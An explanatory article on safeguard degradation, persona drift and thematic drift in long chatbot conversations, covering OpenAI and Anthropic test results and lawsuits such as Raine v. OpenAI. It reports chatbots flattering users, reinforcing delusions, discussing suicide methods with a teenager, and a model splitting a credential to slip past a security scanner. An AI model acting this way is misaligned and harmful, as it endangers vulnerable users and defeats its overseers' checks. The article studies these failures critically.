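# Weakening safeguards in long chatbot conversations and the case for training a stable persona

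## Safeguards, long conversations and persona drift

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers written messages using a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. People use chatbots for search, coding and writing, and also for advice on personal matters, sometimes over very long sessions. Safeguards are the methods companies use to try to prevent harmful replies, from training the model to running software that checks its output. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Families and users have since sued over harm that followed long exchanges.

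Some researchers have concluded that a model should learn to stay in one character, the helpful assistant, throughout a conversation. They hope that a model with a steady character will keep behaving safely. Whether this would help the users most at risk depends on which of at least three possible problems occurs in a long chat.

### Where safe behaviour comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast range of documents. To predict dialogue and fiction well, it needs some grasp of how many sorts of people talk. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the simplest way to turn the pretrained model into a chatbot, which is to lay out a document as a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant", put the person's request in the User's part, and let the model write the Assistant's part. The Assistant is then one of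 many characters the model can produce, and its default manner is the Assistant persona.

Post-training then shapes how that character responds. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning that rewards the replies human raters prefer, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. At this stage the model learns safe conduct, such as suggesting a crisis line or declining to give self-harm instructions, as part of what the Assistant does. Anthropic is confident that this picture captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. If it is incomplete, some safe behaviour may not depend on the persona at all.

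In August 2025, OpenAI described further safeguards around the model. Classifiers (separate programs that score text) automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions. When a user appears to be planning to harm others, a small human team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent and serious, contact the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It also acknowledged that some content got through because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. A steadier persona might reduce the amount of harmful content the classifier has to catch, but it would not make the classifier more accurate.

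### Why earlier replies shape later ones

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do not change while someone chats with it. For each new reply, the application gives the model the conversation so far, and the model extends that text. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. OpenAI's statement that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long exchange therefore describes the same weights working on a different input. A sentence that would prompt a referral to a crisis line at the start of a chat comes, two hundred messages later, at the end of a long text that includes many of the model's own replies.

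On the dialogue-completion picture, those replies are evidence of how this particular Assistant talks, so if it has flattered the user for an hour, more flattery fits the document. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that even a slight bias can accumulate over hundreds of exchanges until it dominates, though he adds that "this is just a theory".

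Users also influence the chatbot's persona. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that a reply's closeness to the Assistant persona depended most on the latest user message, and much less on how close the previous reply had been. The conversation's history still matters, because the user's latest message is partly a reaction to what the chatbot has written.

Operators often put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the top of the document. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models departed markedly from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that this happens because the instructions carry less and less weight as more text follows them. When a session outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or summarise the older part. In the coding sessions behind *ContextEcho*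 (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona, summarising did not reliably undo the changes that had built up.

### Safeguard degradation, persona drift and thematic drift

Safeguard degradation is a fall in the rate of safe replies to comparable requests as a conversation grows longer. For example, a user might write in the third message that there seems no point in going on, and the chatbot replies with concern and the number of a crisis line. Two hundred messages later, after much talk about work and a breakup, the user writes nearly the same sentence. The chatbot is as courteous and recognisable as before, but it offers sympathy without the number. The requests must be comparable because a worse reply to a harder request might reflect the request's difficulty rather than the conversation's length.

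Persona drift is a model's movement away from its Assistant persona during a conversation. Researchers look for it in the model's behaviour or in its activations, the patterns of numbers inside the model while it runs. Suppose a user asks for help with a novel about a lighthouse keeper. Forty messages later, the user asks how to fix the page margins, and the chatbot answers as the keeper, with memories of a childhood by the sea. The chatbot has drifted, but its advice on margins may still be good, and it might still tell a user with chest pains to call an ambulance.

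Thematic drift is the movement of a conversation's subject and tone towards themes nobody asked for, such as spirituality or machine consciousness. For example, a user might ask for help planning a vegetable garden. The replies stay helpful and in the Assistant's usual voice, with correct gardening advice throughout, but they begin to dwell on the cycles of nature, then on the oneness of living things, then on whether a machine might share in that oneness.

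Real conversations can mix all of these, which is why people confuse them, but they can also occur separately. *ContextEcho* found persona drift in long coding sessions, which are far removed from emotional or spiritual talk. It tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found drift across model families, though the amount varied greatly. The drift showed mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. Much of the evidence comes from giving a model a transcript that another model had produced, so it is untested whether all 23 would drift in long sessions of their own.

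Many researchers also use "persona drift" to mean a model falling out of a role that a user or experimenter has assigned to it, such as a simulated patient. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews a study by Yan and colleagues (2024) in which models lost track of the constraints users had set and reverted to their default way of responding. Those models drifted towards the Assistant, whereas the worry about vulnerable users is that models drift away from it, so figures from that literature do not apply to that worry.

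### The Claude Opus 4 conversations

Thematic drift became widely known through a case in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the first prominent report of attractor-like behaviour. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes this as stable sets of behaviours, independent of topic, into which conversations settle, much as a ball rolls to the same low point wherever it is released.

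Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or stretches of empty space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors".

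Secondary accounts tend to blur the figures. Ko and Geiping, for instance, summarise the card as showing that more than 90 percent of self-conversations went through the whole progression to its symbolic end. The card gives 90 to 100 percent only for the opening phase, the turn to consciousness. For the spiritual phase, Anthropic wrote only "most". The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, about 96 times on average. The emoji counts are far more uneven. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, but only 16.5 percent of conversations contained any, and the average of 15 per conversation implies that this one transcript accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total. The chapter also does not define a turn, so 30 turns could mean 30 model replies if a turn is one message by either side, or 60 if it is an exchange.

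Two other facts limit what the case can prove. When the researchers let the instances end the conversation, the instances stopped after about 7 turns, typically after discussing philosophy and exchanging thanks, without entering a spiritual phase. The conversations also had no human participant who might have changed the subject, got bored or asked for something.

The pattern also appeared, less often, in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, some of them harmful. The model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of those interactions. In the example Anthropic printed, an automated auditor tries to draw out dangerous behaviour, and early on the model lays out a scheme of darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. By the end, the conversation has drifted away from that scheme and the model is writing lines in the style of Zen verse. A single excerpt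 cannot show how typical this order is, but it does show that spiritual talk and unsafe talk need not increase together.

Later work has found that other companies' models also reach the spiritual phases. In tests for *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached these phases within the first half of their dialogues and stayed there, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also served as the judge. Not all attractors are spiritual. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn self-conversations, started from five open-ended prompts, whose themes differed by model but stayed roughly the same across prompts. One exchange shrank to slogans about gyms and climbing grades. Ko and Geiping had models debate controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns, and each model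 ended in a region of style and content distinguishable from the others'. This held when they replaced the opposing debate roles with a neutral one.

### The case for persona-stability training

Persona-stability training is training meant to keep a model in its Assistant persona over a whole conversation. The motive that people attach to it, when they have vulnerable users in mind, runs through four premises:

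1. Safe behaviour weakens in long chats.
2. It weakens because the model leaves its trained character.
3. Thematic drift is that same departure.
4. Training against thematic drift therefore protects vulnerable users.

OpenAI has said that safe behaviour in its own product can weaken as conversations get longer. It gave no cause beyond the growing back-and-forth and did not mention a persona. In response, it announced that it would strengthen its existing mitigations.

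The work closest to the claim about the cause is by Lu and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers. They identified a direction inside models, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to its Assistant persona, and found that some kinds of conversation push models away from it. In a post on the paper, Anthropic offers the interpretation that a model that leaves the Assistant persona also leaves the "companies' post-trained safeguards", which greatly raises the chance of harmful character traits. The evidence comes from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and the researchers note that none is a frontier model. The test linking persona to harmful replies also used conversations of only two turns, so on its own it shows that persona affects harmful replies, but not that long conversations weaken the persona.

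Nobody in this literature quite says that thematic drift is the same thing as drift away from the Assistant persona. Ko and Geiping come closest. They draw on a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that post-training never coherently defined the Assistant, and write that on this view persona drift and attractor formation are related. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models very far from the Assistant persona often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which also hints at a connection.

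However, Sam Bowman offered a serious rival explanation in the interview *Claude Finds God*, where he and Kyle Fish discussed the bliss state, which both had seen in their own experiments at Anthropic. Bowman guessed that models learn during fine-tuning to make conversations warmer, more curious and more open-hearted, and that mantras and spiral emoji appear when this tendency builds on itself fifty times. If he is right, a model in the bliss state is still in its trained character, in an exaggerated form. Ko and Geiping's passage also leans toward this explanation, since it adds that without a human partner the character converges on whatever training reinforced most. Fish stressed that the causes remain very uncertain.

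The conclusion about protecting users depends on all of this, and also on training the model to have a stable character, which is broader than training it to avoid a theme. A developer could teach a model never to bring up cosmic unity and still not fix the late-night replies that leave out the crisis line.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the closest a developer has come to giving weakening safeguards as a reason for training a stable persona. Anthropic uses the document to shape its models' character and says it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic writes that a stable identity and good character are "likely to be most positive for users and to minimize safety risks". It wants Claude's character to hold steady in difficult emotional conversations and under persistent pressure, and it aims to strengthen and stabilise that character through training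 on documents like the constitution. The reasons it gives are that a stable identity makes behaviour predictable and probably goes along with better traits in general. Its passages on stability don't mention safeguards that weaken as a chat lengthens, or spiritual themes as something to train out.

Lu and colleagues call for training that anchors models more deeply to their persona, but as a direction for research. They tested an adjustment to the model's activations while it ran, with no retraining. The Claude Opus 4 card presents the bliss state in a chapter on the model's possible welfare, where the question was whether such a state might be good for the model.

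## What developers have said and measured

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published an admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Maria and Matt Raine had just sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The next day, a spokesperson repeated the admission almost word for word for Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

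### The August 2025 admission

OpenAI gave one example, in which ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". A company facing a wrongful-death suit has little reason to invent a weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the weakness was real. It is much weaker evidence of how large the weakness was, because OpenAI gave no failure rate and no conversation length at which failures begin. The example also doesn't hold the request constant, so a harder request may explain some of the failure. Since OpenAI offered no cause, the example fits persona drift, growing sycophancy or a loss of trained habits about equally well.

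The same post also describes failures that do not depend on conversation length. In one, a classifier underrated the severity of some content, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. In another, a user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or take the message as play, and reinforce the belief "by curiously exploring" it. This can happen on the first message. Developers also train their assistants to be curious, so a model that never left its Assistant persona could still make this mistake.

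A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a remedy that leaves open the question of what goes wrong inside the model. It described a router, software that chooses which model answers. OpenAI planned to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI said its tests had found that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. By late October, it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

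Routing a conversation to a different model depends on the system detecting the user's distress, and OpenAI had just admitted that another of its detectors sometimes misclassified text. The replacement model also has to continue the same conversation, including all of the first model's replies.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's first numbers on long conversations came with its 3 October update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI wrote the standard, graded the replies automatically and deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Choosing hard cases is sensible, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between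 them. But OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT fails a suicidal user.

The size of the improvement depends on how one describes it. Going from 77 to 91 percent is a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18 percent rise in the rate of good replies, or a 61 percent fall in the rate of bad ones. Other tests of the same update gave other numbers:

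- In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard in this area had become 65 percent less common. That estimate covers the new model and other safeguards that OpenAI added around it.
- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a narrower test, in which language models check replies only for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The safe share rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent for self-harm intent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent for self-harm instructions. In both categories failures fell by a little under half.
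- Clinicians, in a sample of 630, found 52 percent fewer undesired answers. Their comparison was with GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine had used, and not with the August version of GPT-5.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in roughly one case in four, as OpenAI put their agreement at 71 to 77 percent. A score of 91 percent therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's written guidance, which experts helped to shape, and does not mean that a given clinician would be satisfied with 91 percent of replies.

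None of these figures separates short conversations from long ones. OpenAI has described the group of tests that includes the addendum's categories as "highly multiturn", but a single average over such conversations would not show whether the failures came early or late.

To test reliability in long conversations, OpenAI built a new set of hard ones from real-world scenarios, again choosing those where its models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them. An accompanying chart covers conversations in which users ask for suicide or self-harm instructions. In the caption, OpenAI states that the October model is safer and that its safety holds up better over long conversations. The AI news site AIGazine described the August model's line as falling gradually as chats got longer and the October model's as staying near 100 percent.

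Of OpenAI's figures on this update, the chart comes closest to measuring safeguard degradation, because it tracks one kind of request across conversations of different lengths. If AIGazine's description is right, the August version of GPT-5 had the same weakness as GPT-4o, and OpenAI reduced it within about seven weeks. OpenAI says it did so through written guides to good and bad replies, further training, ideal answers written by clinicians, and product changes. It does not mention any attempt to hold the model to a persona.

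OpenAI did not define a long conversation, say who or what graded these ones, or make clear whether the 95 percent counts conversations or single replies. If it counts conversations, one in twenty on this hard set contains a failure. If it means that each reply has a 95 percent chance of being safe, a user who makes 20 risky requests over a long chat has only about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of getting 20 safe replies, and nearly two such users in three would get at least one unsafe reply. This second calculation treats the replies as independent, which they almost certainly aren't. A model that has replied safely ten times will probably do so again, and one that has given an unsafe reply may give more, so the real chance of a fully safe conversation would lie somewhere between 36 and 95 percent.

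The model scored higher on hard long conversations than on hard conversations about suicide in general (91 percent). This doesn't show that long chats are safer, because the two sets contain different cases. The model scored above 95 percent on the long conversations, so they were probably fairly easy for it, even if OpenAI meant them to be hard.

Small failure rates matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. We don't know how many of them were in long conversations, and the 5 percent failure rate from the hard test set can't be assumed to apply to them.

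### Danger spread over many messages

In 2026 OpenAI turned to a different problem, risk recognition, which means inferring danger from signs spread over many messages that each look harmless. In February it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, said that a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, can be worrying even when no single message is.

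OpenAI published the results on 14 May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It reported that in long single conversations, "safe-response performance improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI ran the tests internally, on conversations it had designed to imitate high-risk situations. It did not state whether people or models graded the results, and it gave no starting rates.

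The 50 percent improvement is hard to interpret without a starting rate. Safe replies could have risen from 20 to 30 percent, with the model still failing most of the time, or from 60 to 90 percent. Some writers also use the phrase to mean that failures fell by half, for example when safe replies rise from 90 to 95 percent.

The most natural reading is a relative rise in the rate of safe replies. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, a rate that grew by half cannot have started above 67 percent. On that reading, ChatGPT had failed to give the intended safe reply in at least a third of these self-harm tests. For harm to others, the old rate of safe replies could have been at most about 86 percent.

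The May results are compatible with the "over 95% reliability" reported seven months earlier because the two tests measure different abilities. In the October chart, users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so the danger is clear from the request itself. In the May tests, earlier parts of the conversation change the meaning of a later request. Someone might describe a terrible month and, a hundred messages later, ask an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine. A model could keep a steady manner and refuse every explicit request, yet still answer that question. A long conversation can help with this second problem because it contains more evidence of danger, provided the model uses it.

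Because signs of danger sometimes appear in a separate, earlier chat, OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about those signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when the system should write a note and how long it should stay relevant. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others, though OpenAI again did not state the starting points.

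OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could affect later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The May work covers suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not delusions or emotional dependence, which OpenAI had treated as separate areas in October.

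Persona-stability training cannot replace this sort of safeguard. If a user confides in a chatbot on Monday and opens a new chat on Thursday, the model starts the new chat with no drift, but it lacks the information from Monday.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's newest flagship model, describes tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, and then with safety context, which brings together warning signs from several conversations. It reported significant gains on every test set. OpenAI chose the cases itself, and it cautioned that these scores are generally not comparable with those from earlier cards because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. The 91 percent from October 2025 therefore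 cannot be used as the starting point for a trend.

The Astra card also includes a better measure of safety over repeated attempts. OpenAI gives a simulated attacker a budget of attempts to trick the model over many messages, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A score of "95%" doesn't show how often the model would manage that. A distressed user who returns to the same request night after night isn't an attacker, but the model similarly has to respond safely every time. A safety score for such users would be more informative if developers calculated it this way.

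### What Anthropic's tests add

In December 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude models that compared single messages with conversations. Anthropic built and ran the tests itself, and left out Claude's system prompt to see the model's own tendencies. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Real chat continued midway |
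|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The drop from the first column to the second does not measure safeguard degradation, because the requests are not comparable. The single messages involve clear risk, while the multi-turn scenarios vary in severity. Anthropic also expects more of Claude in a conversation, where it should ask clarifying questions, offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid refusing or revealing too much. The oldest and newest models are less than two points apart on single messages but 30 points apart in conversation, so single-message tests give a developer little information.

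For the last column, Anthropic had a newer model continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button, and older Claude models had sometimes responded badly in them. Anthropic explained that the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. This fits the view of a chatbot as a system that extends a document. This cause is different from persona drift, because a model can stay consistent with a bad reply while still using the Assistant's usual voice.

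The test also roughly matches the situation of a reasoning model that takes over a troubled chat through OpenAI's router. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered in 91 percent of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent, so a handover can work well, but the result depends heavily on which model takes over.

Anthropic thinks the gains in multi-turn conversations come partly from newer models being better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. Its training data also draw on the company's thinking about Claude's ideal character. This work on character may have contributed to the gains too, but the results don't separate the two effects.

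Scores were far lower when Anthropic repeated the exercise for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 percent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with bad replies, so many may have needed little correction, and Opus 4.5 did not necessarily keep flattering people in the other 90 percent.

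Anthropic attributed Haiku's lead to training that emphasised pushback, which users sometimes found excessive, and said it had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. In effect, it chose a warmer character and accepted that the model would correct users less. Training Opus 4.5 to keep to that character more firmly would preserve this trade-off.

Anthropic also uses one Claude model to play out worrying scenarios with another over dozens of exchanges, while a third grades the transcript and people spot-check the grades. On these tests, the 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. These are relative scores, so like OpenAI's 50 percent figure, they don't show the absolute level of either behavior.

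Later Claude models have not improved steadily. Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. It then described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8, although Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rated the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In multi-turn tests on other subjects, the new model had improved in conversations about biological weapons but become worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. If one stable persona kept the model safe in every long conversation, these results should have moved in the same direction, though differences in the tests' difficulty may also have contributed to the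 mixed results.

### Instructions that fade

OpenAI has come closest to naming a mechanism for weakening safeguards in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), a post about an internal model that works alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (single continuous runs). When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gave no numbers, and the model was working on tasks, not in continuous conversation with a distressed user or anyone else.

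How far this carries over to chat depends on whether a safeguard comes from training or from instructions in the conversation. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to suggest a crisis line, so there may be no instruction for it to forget. Other safeguards are written instructions. Anthropic said that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely dealt with the regressions in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it later found that safety instructions in that prompt also improved the replies of Claude Mythos 5.1. If Claude shares the weakness that OpenAI described, these fixes would be least reliable late in a long chat. Anthropic also notes that its system prompt updates do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude.

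The July post also describes a version of the risk-recognition problem. When security software detected an access credential, it blocked the model, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces later. The scanner never received it whole, and each step could pass on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire run and can pause it. A chat service could similarly use a separate program to read the whole conversation, which would work whatever persona the chatbot had drifted into.

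Anthropic has tried a more direct fix for fading instructions, which users call the "long conversation reminder". Codependent AI, a blog by a Claude user, describes it as text that the system silently adds to the end of a user's message once the chat passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. The blog is a weak source for how the system works, but the placement would make sense if instructions at the top lose influence as the conversation grows.

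The reminder also has drawbacks. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, the critic Bernard Fitzgerald calls it a spectacular failure of design because it turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic while the user watches. His article makes an argument about design and trust, and does not settle whether the reminder makes replies safer. But the safeguard he describes works by changing the chatbot's manner partway through a conversation, and to the user that change can look like the instability that persona training is meant to remove.

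## What the court cases allege and what they can show

A lawsuit in the United States begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they intend to prove. Their lawyers choose which facts to include, and the defendant answers later. Still, complaints against chatbot companies include excerpts from the conversations of people who came to harm, which developers' test scores do not.

### Raine v. OpenAI

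Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first mostly for schoolwork. The *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that it became his closest confidant. Late that autumn he told it he felt lonely and numb, and in December he mentioned suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January 2025, continued the conversations after he described several attempts in March and April, and advised him not to open up to his mother. Adam died on 11 April 2025.

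On 26 August, the day of OpenAI's admission, Matthew and Maria Raine sued several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Four of the family's seven claims concern a defective design and a failure to warn, each argued both as negligence and as strict liability. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. The other three claims are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself. The family wants damages and a court order for stronger safeguards.

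The lawyers allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, counts they attribute to OpenAI's own monitoring systems. They say the systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April. But they say the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. If that is accurate, it is a classifier failure like the ones OpenAI has described.

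*News Alert* (2025), a press notice from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January to 11 percent in March and 17 percent in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. "Chats" here probably means messages, because the complaint elsewhere refers to more than 300 messages in a single day. If 300 was typical, 17 percent would be about 50 messages a day, or 350 a week, but the monitoring system flagged only about 20 a week. Either the system missed most of the dangerous messages or the plaintiffs used a much broader definition, which the notice doesn't give.

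These figures show how much the conversations had turned to suicide, but not whether ChatGPT's replies became less safe. ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but this doesn't prove much, because chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users and a reply that offers a suicide hotline also counts as a mention.

### The claim that OpenAI loosened its rules

The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had twice deliberately weakened its rules on suicide. The press notice described this as a change from alleging reckless indifference to alleging intentional misconduct.

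Under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Its rules on mental health were that the model should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged.

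The documents support part of this. OpenAI did write a rule against leaving the conversation, and the lawyers show that the chatbot's replies to Adam followed a pattern of acknowledging his feelings, reassuring him and inviting him to continue. But the lawyers read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The rule was narrower and covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The February 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

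The plaintiffs say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods in January, so the February revision can't explain how that began, though the May 2024 rules might. The Model Spec is also only a document, so to connect it to Adam's conversations, the plaintiffs would need evidence of how OpenAI used it in training GPT-4o.

If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be a warm listener that never ends the conversation, and it behaved as designed. In that case, training it to keep a stable persona would have preserved the fault.

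The lawyers deny that the weakening of safeguards over long conversations is the main explanation. They call the emphasis on it "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem" and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. But they also use OpenAI's admission to argue that the company hid a known flaw and that ordinary consumers expect safety features to keep working during normal use.

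The lawyers also point to a gap in OpenAI's scores for how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100 percent on single prompts but 73.5 percent in the multi-turn tests published with GPT-5. The lawyers treat this as proof that single-prompt testing had hidden the danger. As with Anthropic's scores, though, the two tests are not directly comparable, so the 26.5-point drop does not measure the effect of conversation length alone.

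### OpenAI's answer

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, and that its November 2025 court response included difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything could be called the cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

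The complaint contains some support for the last two points. It quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since about age 11, and it describes ChatGPT answering several of his messages with suggestions to reach out for help. The lawyers object that ChatGPT then kept talking with him. Both sides could therefore be right about the referrals and still disagree about whether ChatGPT should have stopped the conversation.

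Even if all hundred referrals answered flagged messages, only about one in four of the 377 flagged messages led to a referral. Neither total shows whether referrals became rarer as a chat went on.

The full transcripts could show whether the chatbot's safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. OpenAI filed them under seal, and in December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what becomes public. Someone with access could sort the dangerous messages by their position in each chat and compare the replies to similar ones. They would also have to separate the effect of long conversations from the effect of months of use, because a teenager can be deeply attached to a chatbot without any one conversation being very long. Adam had thousands of exchanges over seven months.

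### Other cases and the failures they allege

The table sorts the main cases by the failure that the plaintiffs emphasise.

| Case | Harm | Main failure alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Design choice (loosened rules), with weakening over length and missed signs as secondary claims |
| Garcia | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Design choice (an emotionally involving companion character) |
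| Shamblin | Suicide of a 23-year-old | Design choice (features that came with GPT-4o) |
| Soelberg | Killing of his mother, then suicide | Agreement with delusions |
| Florida State University | Mass shooting | Missed signs |
| Wan | Death of an epilepsy patient who stopped her medication | Design choice (weak rules on medical advice) |
| Habib | Suicide of a 15-year-old | Thematic drift, followed by missed signs |

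The weakening of safeguards over long conversations is not the main allegation in any of these cases. It may still have played a part, since many of the people in them used chatbots heavily for months.

Garcia v. Character Technologies, which came before the OpenAI suits, concerns Character.AI, the company's app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The terms are not public, and no jury decided what had happened.

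This case does not fit the argument about persona well, because Character.AI's product depends on a model playing characters other than the helpful assistant. Training the model to remain the Assistant would have removed the feature that users came for. Training it to stay in whatever role it was given could have made the alleged harm worse.

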